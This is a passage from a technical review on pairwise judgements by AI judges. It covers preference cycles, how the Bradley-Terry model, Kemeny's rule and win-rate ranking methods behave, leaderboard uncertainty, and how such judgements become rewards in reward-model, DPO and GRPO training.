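In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that cycles come mainly from random error, and they use cycles to find and remove unreliable verdicts from training feedback. Suppose a judge compares every pair of ten answers and makes only one mistake, which is to rank the worst answer above the best. The wrong verdict belongs to eight three-answer cycles and each correct verdict belongs to at most one, so the mistake is easy to identify.

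In simulations, 85% of the verdicts that the researchers' method removed were errors, compared with 20% of verdicts removed at random. But the simulated judges had one true ranking and made independent errors, so the simulations test only the method, not the claim about what causes cycles in real judgements. The researchers acknowledge that answers with different strengths can produce genuine cycles, and that their method may then remove valid preferences.

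Their data also suggest that random error explains only a small part of judges' mistakes. With the prompt used for training feedback, when Qwen3-32B picked a winner between a good answer and a bad one, it picked the wrong one about 14% of the time. If it made independent errors at that rate across all six pairs in a set of four answers, about a third of the sets would contain a cycle. Only 6.7% did, which is what independent errors at a rate of just over 2% would produce. Ties account for some of the gap, but most of the mistakes must have been consistent with one another, and counting cycles cannot detect consistent mistakes.

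### The case for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices combine several rankings, each of which is consistent on its own. They compare a language model to a parliament because the model learns from text by millions of people with incompatible values.

They start from the violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which remained when they fixed the prompt and the order. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit, it chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. However, the average violations were often small. The excess over sampling noise ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about nine points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

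Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture picks ranking *k* with probability π_k. With probability α_k it then chooses at random, and otherwise it follows that ranking's scores:

P(A over B) = Σ π_k × [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(s_A,k − s_B,k)))]

The effective number of rankings summarises each fit, taking the weights into account. Two rankings with equal weight count as 2, while a 90% to 10% split counts as about 1.4.

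| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

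*The fitting procedure did not settle reliably on an answer.

A mixture has many more adjustable numbers than a single scale, so it usually fits the same data better. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden choices. The mixture predicted at least as well as the single-scale models in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

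This is good evidence that one scale with equal noise doesn't fully explain the choices, but weaker evidence that the models contain several rankings. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used only one ranking, although the choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity. One ranking with a constant rate of random choices cannot produce such violations, so the mixture leaves them unexplained in these eight cases, which include three of the four tasks for Gemma 4 31B.

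The fitted rankings may not represent different values, either. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items. In the car dilemmas, by contrast, the mixture fitted to human choices had a main ranking that favoured protecting children and pregnant women, and one with less weight that favoured protecting doctors and executives. Those choices came from many people, which is an obvious source of different rankings.

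The highest counts deserve particular caution because, in the researchers' tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. They also say that the method cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together, such as a tendency to overrate all jokes about animals on some calls and underrate them on others. The model also does not include the prompt or the order, so a fitted ranking might reflect one of the four prompts.

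The moral-choice results of Wasson and colleagues can be reconciled with this account, even though mixtures of rankings fit only 13 of their 60 sets of choices. Chawla and colleagues' model is itself a mixture of rankings, so it could not have fitted the other 47 sets exactly. But Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit within one order of presentation, while Chawla and colleagues asked only whether a mixture predicted pooled choices better than a single scale did. Pooling makes choices look more like a mixture, and a model can improve predictions without being exactly right.

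### Three meanings of "random utility model"

The studies are also hard to compare because they use the term "random utility model" differently. In each version, every item has a value that varies at random, and the judge picks the item with the higher value at that moment. They differ in what kinds of variation they allow:

| Study | Variation allowed | Can it break strong stochastic transitivity? | Can majority choices form a cycle? |
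|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | Independent noise, the same for every item | No | No |
| *Utility Engineering* | Independent noise, with its own amount for each item | Yes | No |
| Wasson and colleagues | Any variation, including noise shared between items | Yes | Yes |

Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" to mean a single scale with equal noise, and they reject that model. They propose a mixture of rankings instead, but any such mixture is a random utility model in Wasson and colleagues' sense. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) also calls the mixture a "random preference model".

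The version in between, from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that some of the violations may also arise because a judge is less certain about some items than others. Suppose A has an average value of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because its description is vague. B and C have averages of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge picks A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C 74%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the last figure to be at least 92%, even though the averages clearly rank A first, B second and C third.

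Chawla and colleagues' test assumes equal noise, so they overstate their result when they say it rules out every single-scale model, including the one in *Utility Engineering*. To find out how much unequal noise explains, a researcher could use a single-scale model that gives each item its own amount of noise and compare its predictions with those of a mixture model.

### How accurate predictions can coexist with cycles

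Other studies find that a single scale fits AI judgements well. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They fitted a value and an amount of noise to each outcome. Larger models answered more decisively, and their answers fit the scale better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

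Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of model to choices by seven newer language models. The outcomes were policies or numbers of lives saved, with lives grouped by religion, nationality or species. The fitted scales correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of language model and topic.

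These results can occur even when the violations follow a pattern. For example, a judge might compare 60 items that fall into 20 groups of three. It always ranks the groups in the same order, but within each group it always prefers the first item to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The best single ranking gets one of the three choices in each group wrong, which makes 20 errors in 1,770 pairs, an accuracy of 98.9%. Only 20 of the 34,220 triples, or 0.06%, form a cycle. Yet every item belongs to a cycle, and repeating the comparisons would not remove any of the cycles.

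Random samples of triples miss these cycles because most triples contain items from different groups. To find them, a researcher needs to sample items close together in the fitted ranking. This also tests the comparisons that matter most for choosing between good answers of similar quality.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how strong preferences are. A single ranking can predict every majority choice correctly even when the choice rates violate both strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality.

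Mazeika and colleagues also pooled the answers from both orders, which can hide cycles that exist in only one of them.

### Whether fitted preferences predict behaviour

Even if a model's choices fit one ranking well, the ranking may not describe anything that guides its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking the seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges then compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

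Across 8,400 such pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. The tasks could reveal differences in effort, because texts written after an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time, with a significant advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. The promised outcome did sometimes matter, as texts that would lead to a clearly harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no promised outcome.

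Preferences predict some other kinds of behaviour better. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that five models gave donation advice that matched their stated preferences. The models also refused more often to recommend donations to recipients they liked less. On a reading test, two models were slightly more accurate when the task favoured a preferred recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer agentic tasks.

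However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models keep working on an agentic task can depend on who receives the resulting donation. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can work longer without producing better results.

Preferences also carry over only partly to choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models won for themselves. Errors about their partners' winnings and the environment varied with the game and the model.

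## Building a ranking from the comparisons

A ranking method returns an order for almost any set of comparisons, including comparisons that form a cycle, so getting an order is not evidence that the judge's preferences fit a ranking. When they don't fit one, different methods can put different items first.

Suppose a judge compares three chatbots, A, B and C, 100 times per pair, showing each chatbot's answer first in half of the comparisons. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, so the majorities form a cycle.

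### Win rate against a baseline

The method that uses the fewest comparisons is to compare every item with one fixed item, the baseline, and rank the items by how often they beat it. The baseline scores 50%. Ranking 20 models this way takes 19 comparisons per request, while comparing every pair takes 190.

| Baseline | A's score | B's score | C's score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 60% | C, A, B |
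| B | 80% | 50% | 20% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 80% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each of the three chatbots comes first under one choice of baseline. A researcher who used only one baseline would see a clear winner and no sign of a cycle, because the judge would never have compared the other two chatbots with each other.

### Average win rate

A researcher who has compared every pair can average each item's win rates against all the others. For N items, the score of item *i* is

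w_i = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ P(i over j), summed over every other item j

*Who can we trust?* (2026) uses this average as its main baseline for other ways of ranking with AI judges. If every pair is compared equally often, the average gives the same order as ranking by total wins, which *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) calls the Borda count, after a voting rule.

A scores (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%, B scores 50% and C scores 40%, so the ranking is A, B, C. C beats A directly, but A's large win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C.

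### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. At those scores, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here A has 120 wins, B has 100 and C has 80, and the fitted scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
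| A over B | 80% | 57% | +23 points |
| B over C | 80% | 57% | +23 points |
| C over A | 60% | 37% | +23 points |

The ranking is again A, B, C, but the predictions are poor. All three differ from the observed results in the same direction around the cycle, and no other scores would remove all three differences. The chi-squared statistic is about 67, and any value above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level.

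A researcher can also find the problem without fitting a model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* that under this model a cycle must be equally likely in both directions. In the example, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384. The reverse cycle has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016, which is 1/24 as large.

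Readers cannot detect a cycle from the scores alone, because the scores depend only on each item's total wins when the number of comparisons per pair is fixed. A judge whose true rates were the predicted 57%, 57% and 37% would produce the same scores without any cycle. Researchers should therefore publish the win rate for each pair alongside the scores.

The fit also cannot give a finite score to an item that wins every comparison. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoid this by giving both items in every pair an imaginary half win against each other.

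### The order that contradicts the fewest verdicts

Kemeny's rule, which dates from 1959, considers every possible order and picks the one that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The example has 300 verdicts and six possible orders:

| Order | Verdicts contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 + 20 + 60 = 100 |
| B, C, A | 80 + 20 + 40 = 140 |
| C, A, B | 20 + 80 + 40 = 140 |
| A, C, B | 20 + 80 + 60 = 160 |
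| B, A, C | 80 + 20 + 60 = 160 |
| C, B, A | 80 + 80 + 40 = 200 |

The rule gives the order A, B, C, which overrides the weakest of the three majorities. Any order would contradict at least 80 verdicts, because that many went against the majority for their pair. This order contradicts 20 more because the three majorities form a cycle, so no order can agree with all of them.

According to *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), Young showed in 1995 that Kemeny's rule finds the most likely true ranking under an error model that goes back to the 18th-century philosopher Condorcet. In that model, every verdict has the same chance of being wrong, however far apart the items are. In the Bradley-Terry model, errors are more common between similar items, which is closer to how AI judges behave. Kemeny's rule is also hard to compute for large sets, because even 20 items have about 2.4 billion billion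 possible orders.

Average win rates, the Bradley-Terry fit and Kemeny's rule all need the sizes of the majorities to produce a single ranking here. If a researcher recorded only the majority winner of each pair, every chatbot would have one win and one loss. All the chatbots would then have the same average win rate and the same Bradley-Terry score, and three orders would tie under Kemeny's rule.

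### Disagreement without a cycle

The methods can disagree even when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. Suppose each pair is compared 100 times, and D beats E 55 times, D beats F 55 times, and E beats F 95 times. The majorities give the order D, E, F. But E's average win rate is 70% and D's is 55%, so ranking by average win rate puts E first. A Bradley-Terry fit also puts E first, because all pairs are compared equally often. Kemeny's rule puts D first, because the order D, E, F contradicts 95 of the 300 verdicts and E, D, F contradicts 105.

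Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that any model that gives each item one score with equal noise may override a narrow majority to fit a strong preference elsewhere. But they also prove that if A beats B directly and does better than B against every other item, A never ranks below B. They further show that an extra win for A over B never lowers A's score relative to any other item.

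Which order is better depends on its purpose. D is the better choice for someone deciding only between D and E, because the direct comparison favours it, but E is better for someone who wants the chatbot that wins most often against this whole group.

None of this could happen if the win rates satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, which means that whenever A beats B, A also does at least as well as B against every other item. If every pair were compared equally often, all four methods would then give the same order, apart from ties and sampling error. The absence of cycles is therefore not enough for a baseline ranking.

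### Twenty models and twenty baselines

Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters using AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests on which a judge normally compares each model with GPT-4-Turbo. They compared 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and they averaged the four probabilities.

They first looked for inconsistencies on individual requests, using groups of three models and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and their count of inconsistencies included several patterns with ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. A single consistent scale can produce that pattern, so the table also gives the rates without the tie rule. Nearly all the inconsistencies that remain without it are true cycles.

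| Models compared | Inconsistent requests, with ties | Inconsistent requests, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| One strong, two similar weaker ones | 5.96% | 1.24% |
| Two similar stronger ones, one weak | 3.98% | 0.99% |
| All three similar | 8.45% | 2.86% |

Inconsistency rose as the models became more similar, but most of it involved ties. For the three similar models, true cycles occurred on only 23 of the 805 requests. In 22 of those, at least one of the three verdicts also reversed when the two answers swapped positions.

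A second measure predicted the third win rate in each group from the other two, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and calculated the gap between the predicted and observed rates. This gap also grew with similarity, from 0.112 to 0.143. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of requests whichever models it compared. Without the tie rule, it was inconsistent on at most 2%. It chose mostly by position, so averaging the two orders produced many near-ties.

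When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the requests, none of the 1,140 possible groups of three models formed a cycle. A cycle appeared when they instead used one call per comparison with a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The ranking still depended on the baseline. When each of the 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. Between any two of the rankings, an average of 61% of the models kept the same rank. Small departures from a single scale are enough to cause this. GPT-4-Turbo split its comparisons with GPT-4o evenly, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

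As a remedy, the researchers compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. They checked the result against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders, so it can also be converted into a number of disagreements:

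| Ranking method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs ordered differently from the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 of 190 |
| All pairs | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 of 190 |
| One baseline, corrected for answer length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 of 190 |
| All pairs, corrected for answer length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 of 190 |

Comparing all pairs improved the length-corrected ranking by only four pairs, much less than correcting for length did. It also used ten times as many comparisons, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from dealing with inconsistent preferences.

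Xu and colleagues also designed SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. It adds models to the ranking one at a time. The judge first compares a new model with a randomly chosen model that already has a score. The program then updates the scores, picks the model with the closest score that the new model hasn't yet been compared with, and repeats. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of ranked models, so the twentieth model faces five opponents instead of 19. By this rule, ranking all 20 models takes 65 pairings instead of 190. Agreement with human rankings was nearly the same as when every pair was compared.

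### Choosing a baseline for newer judges

Both of those judges are old, but baselines matter with newer ones too. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five open models judge all pairs of 22 models on 750 requests, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They calculated the ranking that would result from using each of the 22 models as the baseline. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge. Changing the judge, with all pairs compared, changed the correlation by 0.18.

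The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 requests, so comparing the others with o3 on those requests doesn't help rank them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a request informative about two models if the two get different verdicts against the baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 45% of comparisons were informative when o3 was the baseline, and 61% when the baseline was o3 Mini, which did best on this measure.

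This loss of information makes small differences hard to detect. A researcher needs 617 informative requests to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model does better than another on 55% of them. That means 1,012 requests in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.

A single baseline is still the right choice when the question is about that baseline, such as whether a new training method beats the old one. For up to three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more comparisons than adding an outside baseline. If a larger ranking needs a baseline, they recommend choosing a model from the middle of the group and checking it first on a small sample. In their tests, ten requests were usually enough to identify the least informative baselines.

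### Reporting uncertainty

A ranking needs a margin of error. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) calculate intervals for the differences between items' scores, wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true differences at once. If the interval for a difference excludes zero, the data support ranking one of the two items above the other. They warn that giving each item's score its own interval and looking for overlaps can produce misleading ranges for the ranks.

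*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to turn these results into ranks. An item's best possible rank is one more than the number of items shown to be better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of items minus the number shown to be worse. In the example of A, B and C, the 95% intervals for all three differences together are:

| Difference | Estimate | Interval |
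|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.27 | −0.12 to 0.67 |
| B − C | 0.27 | −0.12 to 0.67 |
| A − C | 0.54 | 0.14 to 0.94 |

Only A and C are separated, so A ranks first or second, B could have any rank, and C ranks second or third. The items don't divide neatly into tiers because B cannot be separated from either A or C, so a researcher should report which pairs are separated instead.

These intervals also put A reliably above C, although C won 60 of their 100 direct comparisons. The calculation accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. More data would narrow the intervals without removing the contradiction, so a researcher should test how well the model fits the data before relying on the intervals.

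A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) therefore ignores differences below a chosen size. On one benchmark, ignoring accuracy differences of up to 2% made previously separate rank intervals overlap.

### Changing the judge, the items or a few verdicts

Han and Kim tested how much the ranking depends on the judge, using models available in late 2026. Five judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests that people had already voted on. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each had 2 of the 36 chatbot pairs in the opposite order from the ranking based on those votes (a Kendall correlation of 0.89). Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each had 6 pairs reversed (0.67), and GPT-6 Luna had 15 (0.17). Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain part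 of its result. The votes measure what users liked, so a lower correlation doesn't show that a judge was wrong.

More verdicts did not always help. Among the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched that preference in all but one pair, with only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to match it reliably in 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts. Agreement between judges did not guarantee a correct conclusion either, because Haiku and Flash-Lite were wrong about the same pair. The choice of judges on a panel also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across model families.

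When the judge's preferences don't fit one scale, the winner can depend on which other items are included. Suppose a researcher adds an exact copy of C to the example. B now beats two opponents 80% of the time, so its average rises from 50% to 60%. A now narrowly loses to two opponents, so its average falls from 60% to 53%. B moves into first place although no verdict has changed. Kemeny's order still has A first after one copy is added, but adding three copies puts B first there too. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a developer could exploit such averages by entering many slightly weaker near-copies of a model.

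Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest number of verdicts whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to one ranked 43rd or lower. Such losses strongly affect the ranking because they are so unlikely under the Bradley-Terry model. Changing the top model took the removal of nine of 49,938 verdicts with an AI judge, and 40 of 2,400 on MT-Bench. This is a worst-case test, since the search picks the most influential verdicts. It shows that the top two models were practically tied, but not that the rest of the ranking is unreliable.

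A useful report includes rankings made with another judge, with several baselines if it uses any, and with each item left out in turn. It should also break the results down by type of request. When Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked five chatbots from about 55,000 human votes, the order changed with the length of the user's request.

### Whether to accept an average ranking

An average win rate accurately describes the comparisons even when they contain cycles, so a few cycles on individual requests are not a problem when finding which chatbot wins most often overall.

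Brocai and Becker add that judges are inconsistent mostly on close pairs, where inconsistency affects the ranking least. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the gap between the two scores, so a reversal between items with similar scores barely affects the fit. Their results with six judges on two sets of school writing support this. How often a judge kept its verdict after a swap predicted the accuracy of its ranking well for the pairs furthest apart (a correlation of 0.90), but not for the closest pairs (0.25, which could be chance). They conclude that researchers should judge a ranking by how well it matches a human one, and not reject it for inconsistencies between close items.

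This argument is weaker when the close items are the ones that matter, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more for leaderboards of the best models. The argument also assumes that the inconsistency is noise, which averages out, but the cycle between A, B and C would remain after any number of comparisons.

The objection is strongest when a rank decides what happens to a person. *Can LLMs Rank?* studied AI judges that prioritised homeless households for housing and patients for emergency care. If the judgements contain many cycles, a person's place in the queue depends on how the ranking method resolves them. A different method could put another patient first without any medical reason for the change.

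The study recommends two checks before using such a ranking. The first is the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the largest number possible, so it is 1 when there are no cycles. Mistral's worst document in Gupta and Kumar's experiment, with 17 cyclic triples out of a possible 20, would score 0.15. The second is the Kendall correlation between rankings from repeated runs. A judge can pass either check and fail the other, since repeating the same cycles every time gives a perfectly stable but arbitrary ranking, and following a new random order on each run gives rankings that have no cycles but don't agree. In the study's data, Llama had the fewest cycles and Qwen had the most stable rankings.

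An average ranking is therefore acceptable for describing overall performance against a named set of rivals, but not for choosing between items that form a firm cycle. A researcher can still report the clear part of the order. If a fourth chatbot lost to each of A, B and C 90% of the time, it would rank last by every method, and the report could leave the other three unranked.

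## Training on the judgements as a reward

Developers use pairwise judgements for training in two main ways. They can fit a reward model to stored judgements and train on its scores, or have the judge compare new answers during training and compute rewards from the results. Both methods turn judgements into numbers, which loses information when the judgements contradict one another.

### Fitting a reward model

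A reward model reads a request and one answer, and returns a score *r*. It learns from pairs in which the judge preferred one answer to the other. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the loss is small when the scores make the judge's choice likely. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the winner scores 1 point higher, and 1.31 if the winner scores 1 point lower.

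This method assumes that each answer has one score and that the noise is the same for all answers. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. The reward model's lowest possible average loss is then 0.69, which it reaches by giving all three answers the same score. A model that predicted the true 80% for every pair would have an average loss of 0.50. Developers may never notice such a cycle, because it needs at least three answers and many preference datasets contain only two per request.

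The developer then trains the language model to write answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution to this problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

A larger β strengthens the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, rearranges this formula to train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

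### Comparing new answers in a group

In the second method, the language model writes several answers to the same request and the judge compares every pair. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then standardises the rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers have a clear order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

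This method needs only an order within each group, not a scale that holds across requests. It also avoids the problem of coarse scores, which often produce ties that provide no training signal. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), half the pairs tied when the stronger of two judges scored each item separately, but only 2.7% tied when the same judge ranked the items together.

The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Scoring eight answers separately takes eight judgements, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training on win rates took about six times as long as training on separate scores. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a version that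 needs fewer comparisons. It splits the group into random pairs and compares each pair in both orders, so eight answers need only eight calls. However, each answer then has only one opponent, so a good answer can lose because that opponent happened to be better, and cycles cannot appear.

### When the order is enough

Picking the best of several answers requires knowing only how they rank. Training without a penalty also requires only the ranking, because the ideal model would then always give the top-scoring answer, whether it leads by 0.01 points or by 10.

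With a penalty, the size of the difference in scores matters. Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time and an ordinary one 99% of the time, and β is 0.2. The formula raises the excellent answer's share to 60% if it scores 1 point higher than the ordinary one, and to 99.6% if it scores 2 points higher.

Bradley-Terry scores can exaggerate trivial differences. If a judge prefers correct spelling to a single mistake 99% of the time, and a true answer to a false one 90% of the time, the difference in score is 4.6 for spelling and 2.2 for truth. Training on those scores would reward correct spelling more than truth.

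A developer who distrusts the sizes can discard them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep only the order of a reward model's scores within each group. The best answer gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The two methods can treat the same group very differently:

| Reward | Advantage from standardised scores | Advantage from ranks |
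|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| 8.9 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 8.8 | 0.54 | −0.67 |
| 2.0 | −1.73 | −2.00 |

The third answer is nearly as good as the first, but rewarding answers by rank makes the model less likely to produce it. This helps if the small differences between answers are real and hurts if they are noise.

Choi and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3 models of three sizes and used GPT-5 to judge the results. For the largest model, the version trained on ranks won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat, depending on the training step and the temperature. It also reached the other version's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Part of that speed may come from larger updates, since ranks make the average squared advantage 1.7 times as large in groups of eight. A fair test would also try standardised scores with a higher learning rate.

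Win rates computed from single verdicts already leave out the sizes of the differences between responses. If a group has no ties or cycles, its win rates are evenly spaced, so they give the same advantages as ranks, apart from a constant factor.

### What a cycle does to the rewards

If three answers each beat one of the others, all three have a win rate of 50%. Every advantage is then zero, so the comparisons are wasted, but they don't push the language model in a wrong direction.

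In a larger group, a cycle may affect only part of the order. If A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, they each get an advantage of 0.58 and D gets −1.73. Training then discourages D without favouring any of A, B and C over the other two, which is reasonable if the judge cannot rank them.

A single wrong verdict can give a better and a worse answer the same reward. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every comparison right except that it picks D over A. A and B then have two wins each, and C and D have one each. Training on these win counts no longer distinguishes the best answer from the second best, or the worst from the second worst.

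### Equal answers, ties and margins

Forcing the judge to choose between equally good answers also creates rewards with no basis. If the judge flips a coin for each pair in a group of three, a quarter of such groups form a cycle and have no effect. In the rest, one answer wins twice, one wins once and one never wins, so their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The answers would get the same advantages if the judge had found large differences between them, because standardising removes information about the size of the differences.

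Random choices make training noisier but cancel out over many groups, unlike choices that follow length or style. Usami and colleagues found that some judges almost always chose a winner between answers that met the same requirements in different words. If such a judge favours longer answers, training on its choices will make answers longer without making them better.

Allowing ties helps with group rewards because a group of equal answers then gets equal rewards. The method that compares random pairs treats a pair as tied if swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict, and leaves both answers out of the update.

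A reward model can learn from ties if its formula has a threshold, like the yardstick τ in a same-different task:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B − τ)

P(B wins) = σ(s_B − s_A − τ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With τ = 1, two answers with equal scores tie 46% of the time, and each wins 27% of the time. If A leads by 2 points, A wins 73% of the time, B wins 5%, and they tie 22%. When the judge reports a tie, the loss is −ln P(tie), which is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training on ties moves the scores closer together.

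If the judge also reports how strong a preference is, the developer can add a margin *m* to the loss:

loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser − m)

With a margin of 1, a 1-point lead gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Choosing *m* is difficult because judges often use rating scales inconsistently. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. Training treats that margin as fixed, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by reversing C and D.

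Chittepu and colleagues applied this idea to DPO with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. When they compared every preference with two weaker ones, accuracy on new pairs was about eight percentage points higher than with the next best method. The gain came from weak preferences, while accuracy on strong ones fell. Sampling the pairs of preferences at random gave lower accuracy but better written answers. The researchers calculated which preference was stronger from existing scores, so the labels always fitted a single scale. A judge asked directly might give contradictory answers, as Ford and colleagues found with amounts of money.

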